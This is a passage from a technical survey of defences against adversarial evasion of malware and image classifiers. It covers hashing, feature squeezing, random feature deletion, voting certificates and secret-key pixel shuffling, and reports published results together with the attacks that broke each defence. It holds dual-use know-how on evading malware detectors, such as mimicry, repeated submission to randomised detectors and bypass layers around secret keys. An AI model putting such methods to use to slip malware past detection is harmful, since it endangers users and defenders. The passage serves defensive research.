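With ten changes and K = 128, this is about 0.91, so about 233 of 256 samples should be unaffected. The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses the changes without knowing which features the hash picked. An attacker who knew could target the ones that appear most often.

A more elaborate version gives about 116 randomly picked features to a small decision tree, which sorts apps into eight groups using a few yes-or-no tests. The network receives only the app's group. Many changes to the app leave its group the same, and the tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

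Both versions can include a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore a hashed app from a corrupted copy. It restores unfamiliar inputs badly, so the system rejects any app with a large restoration error. Li and colleagues set the error limit so that 99.9% of ordinary apps in a validation set would pass.

They then altered 496 malicious apps with four attacks that only added features. Three of the attacks could add up to 30 features. The fourth, mimicry, copied features from harmless apps with no limit on the number.

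| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of three attacks, up to 30 additions | Accuracy under mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 0.6% | 13.0% |
| Random deletion | 91.9% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial training | 92.2% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Simple hash with autoencoder | 92.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| Tree hash with autoencoder | 91.7% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

Hashing did far better than deleting features at random, and clean accuracy barely fell. But much of the gain came from the autoencoder. Without it, accuracy under mimicry was 52.9% for the simple hash and 74.1% for the tree hash. One attack on the simple hash did worse when it could add more, with accuracy at 89.9% for up to ten additions and 96.2% for up to 30. The autoencoder may explain this too, since an app with many odd additions is easier to reject.

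These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The attacker had the right training data and raw features, but crafted the altered apps on a surrogate that was an ordinary neural network without hashing or an autoencoder. The results of Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a surrogate closer to the defended model would have made the attack more effective. Li and colleagues left white-box attacks for future work. An attacker who knew the design could train a surrogate on hashed features, or replace the trees with a smooth approximation, and choose additions that the autoencoder restores well.

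### Rounding and smoothing values

Feature squeezing keeps every feature but allows it fewer values. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tried two methods on images. The first rounds each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, to i bits:

T(x) = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

Reducing each pixel to one bit makes it either black or white. A pixel at 0.1 can rise by 0.3 and still come out as 0, so the reduction erases any change by the attacker that is too small to cross the cutoff. The second method, smoothing, replaces each pixel with a value such as the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.

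Rounding and smoothing stop different attacks. On MNIST, one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against a Carlini–Wagner attack that changes many pixels slightly, but left it at 0% against a version that changes a few pixels drastically. Smoothing over two-by-two windows did better against such changes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised average accuracy across eleven attacks from 2% to 77%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%.

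Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a squeezer alone. They used squeezing mainly to detect attacks, by running the same classifier g on the original image and on a squeezed copy and measuring how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are:

score = ‖g(x) − g(T(x))‖₁.

The score is the sum of the differences over all classes and runs from 0 to 2. Squeezing should barely affect an unaltered image but should undo a finely tuned attack, so a high score suggests tampering. If the system uses several squeezers, it takes the highest score. It caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrongly flagged around 5% of unaltered images.

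None of those attacks took the squeezing into account. An attacker who knows about one-bit rounding can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at either 0.49 or 0.51. Rounding turns this into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants, because it enlarges a difference of 0.02 to a difference of 1. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) points out that a badly designed squeezer can enlarge a perturbation in this way instead of removing it.

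Xu and colleagues reply that comparing the two answers would easily expose the grey image. But some successful attacks can also pass this comparison. Their detection threshold for CIFAR-10 was a difference of about 1.14. Suppose the classifier gives an altered picture of a cat a 55% chance of being a truck and a 45% chance of being a cat, and squeezing restores the answer to 100% cat. The two answers differ by 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so the picture passes as a truck even though squeezing undid the attack. An attacker who wants a more confident error has to find a change that still affects the classifier's answer after squeezing.

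The detector sometimes missed cruder attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of Carlini–Wagner images but only 21% of those made with the much simpler fast gradient sign method. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) partly explains the difference. Carlini–Wagner attacks change the input as little as possible, so the changes are easy to undo. An attacker who expects squeezing can make larger changes. Xu and colleagues argue that this may make the image unrecognisable and that their detector considerably complicates an informed attack, but they accept that they cannot guarantee such an attack would fail.

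In later tests, the stand-in attack defeated related transformations, including thermometer encoding and, in the *DRIFT* tests, JPEG compression. Rounding should be open to the same attack because its output stays close to its input. Those tests attacked transformations used on their own, so they are weaker evidence about a detector that compares two answers.

Squeezing often can't be used for malware detection because, as Li and colleagues point out, it has no effect on features that are already yes or no. It can be applied to counts, as in the version of PDFRate that turned them into yes-or-no values and resisted EvadeML.

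### When fewer features help the attacker

An attacker who alters a picture gains nothing from changes that the classifier ignores, but a spammer can still sell something with the part of a message that the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied spammers who replace a suspicious word with a synonym or a misspelling. If a filter counts "money" but its designer has dropped "cash" to keep the list short, the spammer can switch to "cash" without weakening the message. Attackers can make similar substitutions in malicious scripts, because Unix has several commands that display a file.

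Earlier models of evasion charged the attacker for every feature that differed from the ideal message:

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik changed the cost so that the attacker could replace a feature with an equivalent one cheaply. They then trained four types of classifier on the Enron email collection, using between 5 and 1,000 words, and simulated attackers with a limited number of queries. Without an attacker, errors stopped falling after a certain number of words. With one, the best number of words was higher, and easier substitution made the damage from evasion worse.

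Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) came to the opposite conclusion in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, then looked for the smallest change to an input that would cause an error. For telling sevens from nines, using 10 pixels instead of 784 made the classifier five times as secure on their combined measure and reduced accuracy by about 4.5%. For detecting ransomware, using 10 features instead of 232 made it about 3.5 times as secure and reduced accuracy by about 6%.

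Both results can be right, partly because the two papers measure effort differently. Bao and colleagues divide the size of the change by a factor that grows with the number of features, reasoning that a given change is more conspicuous when there are fewer features. Without this adjustment, their results for the digits are mixed. With 10 pixels instead of 784, an attacker minimising the total change needed only a third as much, while one minimising the largest change to any single pixel needed ten times as much. Someone who wants an altered image to look normal will care about the largest change, but a spammer or malware author who has to make each edit by hand will care more about the total.

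The attackers also differ in what they can change. In the experiments of Bao and colleagues, an attacker could succeed only by changing features the classifier still used, so removing a noisy pixel gave the attacker fewer features to change. The spammers, however, could switch to words outside the list. Bao and colleagues recognise this problem, giving the example of a spammer who writes "prof1t" for "profit", but treat it as a flaw in the original choice of features. They argue that if that choice was reasonable, the features that selection removes should be of little use to the attacker. Whether this holds depends on the field. In the toy case, the malware author might send messages over the internet instead of by SMS. The original detector has no feature for that, so the app's score falls from 4 to 2 and the app passes.

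One remedy, used by Li and Vorobeychik, is to merge interchangeable words into a single feature that records whether any of them appears, so that switching from "money" to "cash" does not change the feature's value. Like hashing, this groups words into buckets, but the buckets are chosen to match the attacker's substitutions. The method often beat earlier specialised methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on another collection, Ling-spam. A second method, which accounted for the attacker's best response during training, outperformed all the alternatives on every dataset. It used more features as the simulated attacker was allowed more queries.

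### Removing the features attackers use

A defender can also choose which features to drop based on what an attacker would exploit. Malware writers want only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as harmless, so Bao and colleagues suggest removing only the features that indicate harmless behaviour. Without music, maps and settings, the toy detector has no negative weights, so nothing an attacker adds can lower the score. Its threshold would have to rise, however, because harmless apps would also lose the features that lowered their scores.

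Sun and colleagues tried a version of this on a real Android detector. They used the SHAP scores that had guided their attack to rank features by how far each could swing the detector's decisions and in how many apps. They then removed the top 220 and retrained the detector. Detection of ordinary malware fell by 7.34 percentage points, to 87.78%, while detection of evasive samples rose by more than 55 points. For comparison, they also retrained the detector without the 220 features that contributed most to accuracy. That version caught only 80.56% of ordinary malware and 67.3% of the evasive samples it was tested on. The first retrained detector caught 78.2% of a different set of evasive samples.

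The gain may not last against an attacker who adapts. To test the first detector, Sun and colleagues altered the 75 features that mattered most for accuracy, 26 of which also ranked among the 75 most exploitable. They do not report repeating the attack on the retrained detector. An attacker with access to it could calculate new SHAP scores and alter the most exploitable remaining features.

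## Does deleting features at random make evasion harder?

Deleting features at random makes evasion harder for an attacker who gets one attempt and plans it around a single guess at which features will be kept. It does less against an attacker who averages over many guesses, and the randomness helps an attacker who can submit the same file repeatedly. Deletion gives firmer protection when the system classifies many copies of an input, each with features deleted at random, and takes a vote, but only against small changes.

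### Masking the input

Wenbo Guo and Xinyu Xing worked on random deletion before they co-wrote LEMNA. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, call their method random feature nullification. For each input x, the defender draws a mask I, a list of zeros and ones as long as x, and computes

f(x) = g(x ⊙ I),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A one lets the feature through and a zero deletes it. During training every example gets its own mask. The share of zeros, p, comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the zeros fall in random positions. Once the classifier is in use, p stays at its average value, but the positions are still random.

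Dropout, a standard training technique, also switches off random parts of a network, to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. But dropout stops when training ends, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same input, and an attacker can compute its gradient as usual.

Suppose the toy detector keeps three of its six features at random, with the weights and the threshold unchanged. It flags the original malicious app under only 9 of the 20 possible masks, so the detection rate for that app falls from 100% to 45%. The evasive version, with the music player and the map, always passed before, but the detector now flags it under 6 masks, or 30%. One of these masks keeps SMS, root and maps, which gives a score of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Random deletion sometimes removes the features the attacker added, but it also removes features that mark the app as malicious.

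Retraining reduces the loss, because the detector learns to decide from fewer features. Even lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises detection to 55% for the original app and 45% for the evasive one, but the detector then flags some harmless apps. For example, an app that sends texts and shows maps scores 1 and used to pass, but is now flagged under the 6 masks that keep SMS and drop maps.

### The original experiments

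Wang and colleagues tested the method on Windows audit logs, which record what a program does as it runs. Each of the 10,000 yes-or-no features stands for an event or a short sequence of events. The test set had 6,000 programs, half of them malicious. The attacker could add up to 10 features to a malicious program, for example by making it load extra system libraries, but could not remove any. Resistance is the share of altered programs that the detector classified correctly.

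| Defence | Clean accuracy | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Dropout | 93.16% | 13.96% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
| 10% of features deleted | 95.22% | 36.46% |
| 50% deleted | 93.18% | 51.43% |
| 80% deleted | 93.08% | 62.30% |
| 90% deleted | 90.88% | 64.86% |
| 80% deleted, with adversarial training | 94.81% | 68.77% |

Wang and colleagues chose a deletion rate of 80% as the best balance. At that rate, only two of the attacker's ten additions reach the classifier on average. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they attributed to the sparseness of the logs. Adversarial training did worse than no defence, which is odd because it did far better than deletion in Li and colleagues' Android tests. Wang and colleagues may have used a weak version of it.

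The image experiments deleted half of the pixels and used the fast gradient sign method as the attack, with the step size expressed as a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, step 0.15 | MNIST, step 0.35 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, step 0.15 | CIFAR-10, step 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.43% | 8.19% | 0.01% | 73.59% | 19.48% | 10.68% |
| Dropout | 98.61% | 19.51% | 0.96% | 81.07% | 17.43% | 16.40% |
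| Adversarial training | 97.46% | 67.68% | 7.62% | 80.62% | 33.97% | 13.73% |
| Deletion | 96.78% | 83.69% | 60.69% | 74.02% | 67.85% | 41.29% |
| Deletion and adversarial training | 96.11% | 91.28% | 78.18% | 74.12% | 71.03% | 49.84% |

On CIFAR-10, dropout brought clean accuracy to 81%, and deleting only 10% of the pixels gave 80%. Deleting half of the pixels gave an accuracy six or seven points lower than these. Deletion seems not to reduce accuracy when compared with the undefended network, which was a poor baseline.

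### Can the attacker still compute a gradient?

Wang and colleagues argue that the random mask I makes the gradient impossible for an attacker to compute, because the chain rule requires the derivative of x ⊙ I with respect to x, which contains I. They think the attacker can do no better than guess a mask I*. A change δ planned with that guess reaches the classifier as δ ⊙ I* ⊙ I. With 80% deletion, each mask keeps a fifth of the features, so only about 4% of the ideal change remains after both masks.

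But the attacker doesn't need to know which mask the defender will draw. Averaging the gradient over many masks works here too, as it did for the toy detector that ignored half its features. With 80% deletion, the average is a fifth of the true weights instead of half. A single mask deletes any given feature 80% of the time, but the chance that 30 masks all delete it is about 0.1%. In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on which others survive, so the average takes more work to estimate. Carlini and colleagues warn that a vast number of possible random draws need not make an attack vastly harder, because an input that fools the classifier under a moderate number of draws will often fool it under a new one. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised input-processing defences it examined.

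Averaging would not fully undo the effect of deletion, because the defender would still delete most of the attacker's ten additions. But it would let the attacker choose the best ten from all the features, instead of from the one-fifth that a single guessed mask keeps. Wang and colleagues did not try this, so their 62.30% is not the lower limit on resistance that they take it to be. Even their weaker attacker got 37.7% of the altered programs misclassified, which contradicts their conclusion that crafting such samples is impossible.

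### Independent tests

Li and colleagues deleted about 30% of the features in their Android experiments and saw modest gains. When the attacker could add up to ten features, accuracy was 68% to 71%, compared with 51% to 58% without a defence. With up to 30 additions, it fell to between 12% and 40%. They concluded that the method was not effective against any of their four attacks. Wang and colleagues had also seen only a small gain at 30% deletion, from 30.00% to 38.56%, so the two sets of results are more similar than the conclusions drawn from them. Li and colleagues did not test the 80% rate.

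Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, got much worse results on 398 Android apps, half of them malicious, described by 330 permissions. Their network missed 11.7% of unaltered malware without a defence and 85.6% with random deletion, so most malware could evade the defended network without an attack.

| Attack | Malware missed, no defence | Malware missed, random deletion |
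|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| Iterated fast gradient sign, two versions | 100% | 9.8% and 13.7% |
| Adding the most influential features one by one | 100% | 100% |
| Adding features at random | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Additions chosen by a generative network | 77.1% | 100% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe, because adding features at random should not make malware so much easier to catch than leaving it alone. The test set had only about 50 malicious apps, and Podschwadt and Takabi attribute the wide variation to the randomness of the network. They also do not report the share of features they deleted. Their results suggest that deletion can ruin a detector with few features to spare, but they do not reliably measure how well it resists attack.

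### The limits of random preprocessing

Random deletion is one of many defences that alter an input at random before classifying it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging gradients over many random draws. They removed the averaging, adjusted the size and number of the attack's steps, and still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long attack averages over the randomness without doing so at every step. Against the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, their attack needed only 200 gradient calculations, while the earlier one had used 30,000. Another of the five defences switches off random units inside the network, and so closely resembles random feature nullification.

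Averaging did help against heavy random noise. An attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for one that took 1,000 steps without averaging. Deleting 80% of the features is also a strong disturbance, so averaging would probably help an attacker there too.

Gao and colleagues also identify a conflict between accuracy and protection. A random defence hinders the attacker by making the classifier's answers vary. The same variation causes mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the defender retrains the classifier to ignore it, and the protection shrinks. They prove this for a simple case. Each input is one number, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks at its sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the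 attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| With the random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

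Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the defence seems to help only because the defended classifier gets fewer answers right before any attack. Under attack, it makes more mistakes than the undefended classifier (last column). Retraining and voting restore the accuracy and remove the apparent gain.

The toy detector behaves the same way. With the threshold at 1, 11 of the 20 masks flag the original app and 9 flag the evasive one. A majority vote over all the masks therefore flags the original app but not the evasive one, as the detector did with all its features.

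Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a defence that applies several random transformations to each image. After they retrained the classifier on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Random feature nullification includes such training from the start. It may still offer some protection, because a classifier cannot use features it never receives, however it is trained.

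### Attackers who can try again

A randomised classifier may give different answers for the same file. With the original threshold, the toy detector with deletion misses the unaltered malicious app 55% of the time, so an attacker who submits it three times has a 91% chance of getting it through at least once. The detector without deletion would catch it every time. An attacker who sends an app to thousands of phones, each using its own random mask, makes thousands of attempts at once.

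If a classifier draws new random values for each query, an attacker can resubmit the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the classifier is right about an input with probability q, it is right N times in a row with probability qᴺ. At q = 95%, the chance of being right on all of 20 attempts is only 36%. If the defender draws the random values once and keeps them, average accuracy on the first attempt is the same, but repeating an input gains the attacker nothing. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a defence that adds random noise and takes a vote became less robust than its fixed version as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote covered 100 noisy copies.

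Newer defences are designed to account for repeated queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which disguises the scores that a classifier returns, rejects a randomised version of its own method because an attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared, and would need only about five times as many queries to do so. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a model through its answers, fixes the random choices for each input so that a repeated query always gets the same reply, but any input the defence gets wrong then stays wrong. A malware author could also get around such a scheme by making a trivial change to the file, if that were enough to produce a new mask.

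Randomness can still help when attackers can't easily make repeated attempts. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) proves that a random model can do better in the worst case than any fixed one, if the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the random choice. For example, suppose a defender has two equally good detectors, and no single app can fool both. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can always evade it, but if the defender tosses a coin to choose one each time, each attempt succeeds only half the time. Over ten attempts, however, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

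Attackers who search by querying the classifier also do worse when they can make only a few queries, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found randomised defences quite resistant to such searches. Dashtbani and colleagues later showed how much of that resistance an attacker can remove by repeating each query ten times.

### How much of the protection comes from randomness?

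Lucas and colleagues held the random values in three defences constant and attacked the defences again. Two were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Under attack, its accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from the cleaning.

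Stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces the fall from the 70.64% that its inventors reported to about 46% under better averaging attacks, and to 16.8% when the attacker knew the random values. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced the test with known random values, concludes that diffusion-based defences mainly use randomness to avoid effective attacks and cannot remove the attacker's changes. The attack that Lucas and colleagues used on the fixed version was probably too weak to reveal this.

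The drop from 46% to 16.8% also means that averaging does not fully cancel the randomness. Liu and Wei found that the internal noise affected the cleaned image about 170 times as much as a small change to the input did, so the attacker gets a poor estimate of the best direction in which to change the image. Some protection remains when the noise is fixed, which they attribute to compression. Inputs scattered around an image at a typical distance of 1.0 came out only 0.24 from their centre, so the cleaning had shrunk most of the attacker's changes.

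Other kinds of attack can overcome the noise completely. In *TARO* (2026), an attack called DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion defences to 0.0% by making broad, smooth changes and averaging over 20 draws. These changes are not bound by the usual per-pixel limit, so the result is not directly comparable with the 46%.

### Voting over many masks

A defender can delete features without making a new random choice for each input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over random values drawn in advance can perform almost as well as the random classifier it replaces. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. Choosing 10 features out of 10,000, as in the experiment of Wang and colleagues, allows about 10³³ combinations, the natural logarithm of which is only about 77.

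Voting can also give a guarantee. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, apply it to a malware detector that reads a Windows program as a sequence of bytes. They delete each byte with probability p, classify what remains, and take a vote over many such copies. Suppose a share μ of the copies gives the right answer and an attacker alters r bytes. If the deletion happens to remove all r of them, the remaining copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability pʳ, so the attacker can change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. The right answer keeps its majority as long as

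μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

When 99.5% of bytes are deleted at random and the vote is unanimous, the detector's verdict is guaranteed not to change if an attacker alters up to 138 bytes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts or removes bytes, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
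|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | None | 98.9% | None |
| Public sources | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Public sources | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VirusTotal | None | 98.9% | None |
| VirusTotal | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VirusTotal | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. Deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the programs from public sources, but by 12 points on those from VirusTotal, a service that scans files submitted by its users.

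By the same reasoning, the deletion rates in the earlier experiments were too low for a guarantee. With 80% deletion, even a unanimous vote would be safe against only three added features, but Wang and colleagues let their attacker add ten. A guarantee against ten would require a deletion rate of more than 93%.

A guarantee of 137 bytes is also small, at about 0.06% of a typical file in the tests. The text that Skylight Cyber's researchers added to get malware past Cylance would probably have exceeded that limit. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. The voting detector resisted four of them better than the ordinary detector did. For one attack that had no known defence, it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

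## Does a secret key protect the features?

A secret key makes evasion harder for an attacker who has to guess the key or rely on an ordinary surrogate model. It protects much less against an attacker who can submit inputs and read the answers, or who has a copy of the trained classifier, because training leaves traces of the key in the classifier's weights. One prominent scheme, which shuffles the pixels within small blocks of an image, had about 90% accuracy under attack in its inventors' tests but 0% in a later independent test.

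### Shuffling the whole image

Taran and colleagues observe that attackers usually know as much about a defence as the defender does, or can easily learn it. They set three requirements to change this. First, the defender must have an information advantage, so the algorithm is public but the key k in f(x) = g(T(x, k)) is secret. Second, the transform T must not depend on the data, because an attacker with the training set could then work it out, as with the matrix B in principal component analysis. Third, the attacker must never see the values inside the system, including the output of T. They also want each classifier to have its own key, so that two self-driving cars would shuffle their images differently.

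A system that shuffles pixels with a secret key must also hide the shuffled output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. An attacker who could read the shuffled output could submit two images in which every pixel has its own pair of brightness values, one from each image (there are 256² = 65,536 possible pairs). Finding each pair in the output would show where each pixel had moved. Two queries would therefore reveal the whole key, even though there are 784! possible keys.

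Taran and colleagues tested the shuffle on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. Clean accuracy differs between attacks because the researchers used a different network for each.

| Data and attack | No defence: clean → attacked | Shuffled: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner (worst of three versions) | 99.0% → 0% | 97.0% → 85.5% |
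| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 99.0% → 7.9% | 98.6% → 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner (worst of three versions) | 92.5% → 0% | 88.5% → 86.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 91.4% → 39.4% | 88.8% → 72.5% |

The shuffle restored most of the lost accuracy, but the attacks were weak. The description of the experiments suggests that Taran and colleagues crafted the altered images on a classifier without the shuffle and then tested them on one with it. Taran and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and can see the classifier's answers, but the attacks used neither advantage. They left testing attacks that work without gradients for future work.

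### Shuffling within blocks

Shuffling a whole image breaks up the patterns among neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks depend on. This matters little for handwritten digits but a great deal for photographs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) found that a network trained on fully shuffled images reached only 65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

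Their solution, which they introduced in AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, is to shuffle only within small blocks:

1. Divide the image into blocks of M by M pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each block holds n = 3M² numbers.
2. Use the key to generate one random ordering α of the positions 0 to n − 1.
3. Rearrange every block in the same way, so that position i receives the number from position α(i): p′(i) = p(α(i)).
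4. Put the blocks back where they were.

For example, if a block holds the numbers 10, 20, 30, 40 and α is (2, 0, 3, 1), the result is 30, 10, 40, 20. The defender trains the network on images shuffled in this way and shuffles every incoming image with the same key. The shuffling scrambles the picture's detail but preserves its overall layout.

Block size affects both accuracy and the number of keys. In the table below, the attacker used an iterated gradient attack that could change each colour value by up to 12.5% of its range, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

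| Block | Numbers per block | Possible keys | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 12! ≈ 5 × 10⁸ | 94.1% | 71.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 48! ≈ 10⁶¹ | 91.6% | 84.7% |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 192! ≈ 10³⁵⁶ | 85.4% | 78.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 768! ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 73.5% | 67.6% |

AprilPyone and Kiya considered four-by-four blocks the best compromise. They also tested the defence against an attacker who shuffles the image with a guessed key, attacks the result and then reverses the shuffle. Accuracy was 89.7% when this attacker could change each value by about 3% of its range, and 61.6% when the limit was 12.5%. They cite 46% for adversarial training at the 3% limit, but that defence has no secret key and has to withstand an attacker who knows everything.

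Their longer paper adds two other transformations. One inverts half the numbers in each block, so that dark becomes bright, and the key determines which half. The other encrypts half the numbers, replacing each brightness level with another according to a fixed table. On ImageNet, all three transformations kept clean accuracy at about 72%, compared with 73.7% for an undefended network, and no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time.

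### Why the number of keys is misleading

The number n! counts every possible ordering as a separate key. Searching 10⁶¹ orderings for the exact one would be hopeless, but an attacker may not need the exact one.

An attacker who has stolen the shuffled weights of the toy malware detector faces 6! = 720 possible keys, each a different order of the six features. Two of these keys are equally correct, because music and maps both have a weight of −1 and swapping them makes no difference. A key that confuses SMS with root commands gives both the wrong weights, but the attacker would still get the right verdict for 58 of the 64 possible apps. An attacker who only wants to know which three features lower the score can use any key that assigns music, maps and settings, in any order, to the three inputs with negative weights. There are 3! × 3! = 36 such keys, so a random guess works one time in 20.

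Image keys have even more near-duplicates, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and swapping them hardly changes the picture. AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge that a key close enough to the right one may fool the model, and they tested whether an attacker could find one. Their attacker has the network's weights and a batch of 128 images. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two positions, and keeps the swap if the network's accuracy on the batch improves. A block of 48 numbers has 1,128 possible swaps, so ten rounds of trying them all take about 11,000 accuracy checks.

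| Transformation (4 × 4 blocks) | Attack success, random key search | Attack success, search by swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Inverting | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Encrypting | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The search defeated inversion, even though inversion has about 3 × 10¹³ possible keys. Each position is either inverted or not, so the attacker can correct the positions more or less one at a time. The search did not defeat shuffling or encryption, but this shows only that improving a key by single swaps did not work against them.

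Larger blocks gave inversion many more possible keys but made it less secure. With 16-by-16 blocks there are more than 10²²⁹ keys, but a gradient attack with a guessed key succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 4.6% for four-by-four blocks. Two-by-two blocks have only 924 keys, so an attacker with the weights could try them all.

### Getting around the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to defeat block shuffling without searching for the key. Their attacker has the trained network g and the training data, as in the tests by AprilPyone and Kiya, but can't compute T or see the system's answers. The attacker puts a new adjustable layer h in front of g and trains it to make g classify ordinary images correctly, while keeping g itself fixed:

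h* = the h that minimises the average of J(g(h(x)), y) over the training data.

The network g takes its pixels in the secret order, so h can make g accurate by learning to put them in roughly that order. Once h is trained, g(h*(x)) behaves much like the defended classifier but has an ordinary gradient, which the attacker can use to craft adversarial images. Rusu and colleagues call this a Parametric Bypass Approximation.

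For block shuffling, h only needed to be a linear layer, which multiplies the numbers in a block by a matrix. A matrix with 48 × 48 = 2,304 entries can represent any shuffle of a four-by-four colour block. Its entries can also be fractions, so training can improve them all gradually, whereas the swapping search could only move from one complete ordering to another.

Rusu and colleagues also tested a more elaborate defence of their own, called LINAC. For each image, it trains a small neural network to predict a pixel's colour from its position. A secret 64-bit number determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels. LINAC stops the training early, reads 256 numbers per pixel from one of the network's middle layers, and gives these to the classifier in place of the colours. This roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

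The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each value by about 3% of its range.

| Attack | Block shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Images crafted on an ordinary surrogate | 60.7% | 81.9% |
| Images crafted on ten surrogates with guessed keys | Not tested | 75.6% |
| Images crafted on an adversarially trained surrogate | 21.2% | 39.2% |
| Bypass | 0% | 35.3% |

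The bypass brought block shuffling to 0%. The 21.2% result also matters because that attack used neither the key nor the defended network's weights, only an adversarially trained surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues likewise found that the choice of surrogate can greatly change how secure a defence looks. AprilPyone and Kiya attacked with a surrogate trained using a guessed key and succeeded only 5% of the time, but they did not report trying an adversarially trained surrogate.

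LINAC did better, but its 35.3% is below the 47% that adversarial training kept, without a secret, in tests by Athalye and colleagues. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it is robust. When they tried 100,000 wrong keys, the classifier was still right about 30% of the time on average, and 57% of the time with the best of them. Random guessing would give 10%, so even with this complicated transformation, a wrong key preserves some of the information the classifier needs.

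In 2018, Taran and colleagues argued that an attacker who could not see the output of T would be unable to train a bypass. But Rusu and colleagues later trained one using only the labels of the training images and the weights of g. They did not test it on whole-image shuffling, where the matrix for an MNIST image would have 784² = 614,656 entries, though a layer of that size is not unusually hard to train.

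### Using several keys

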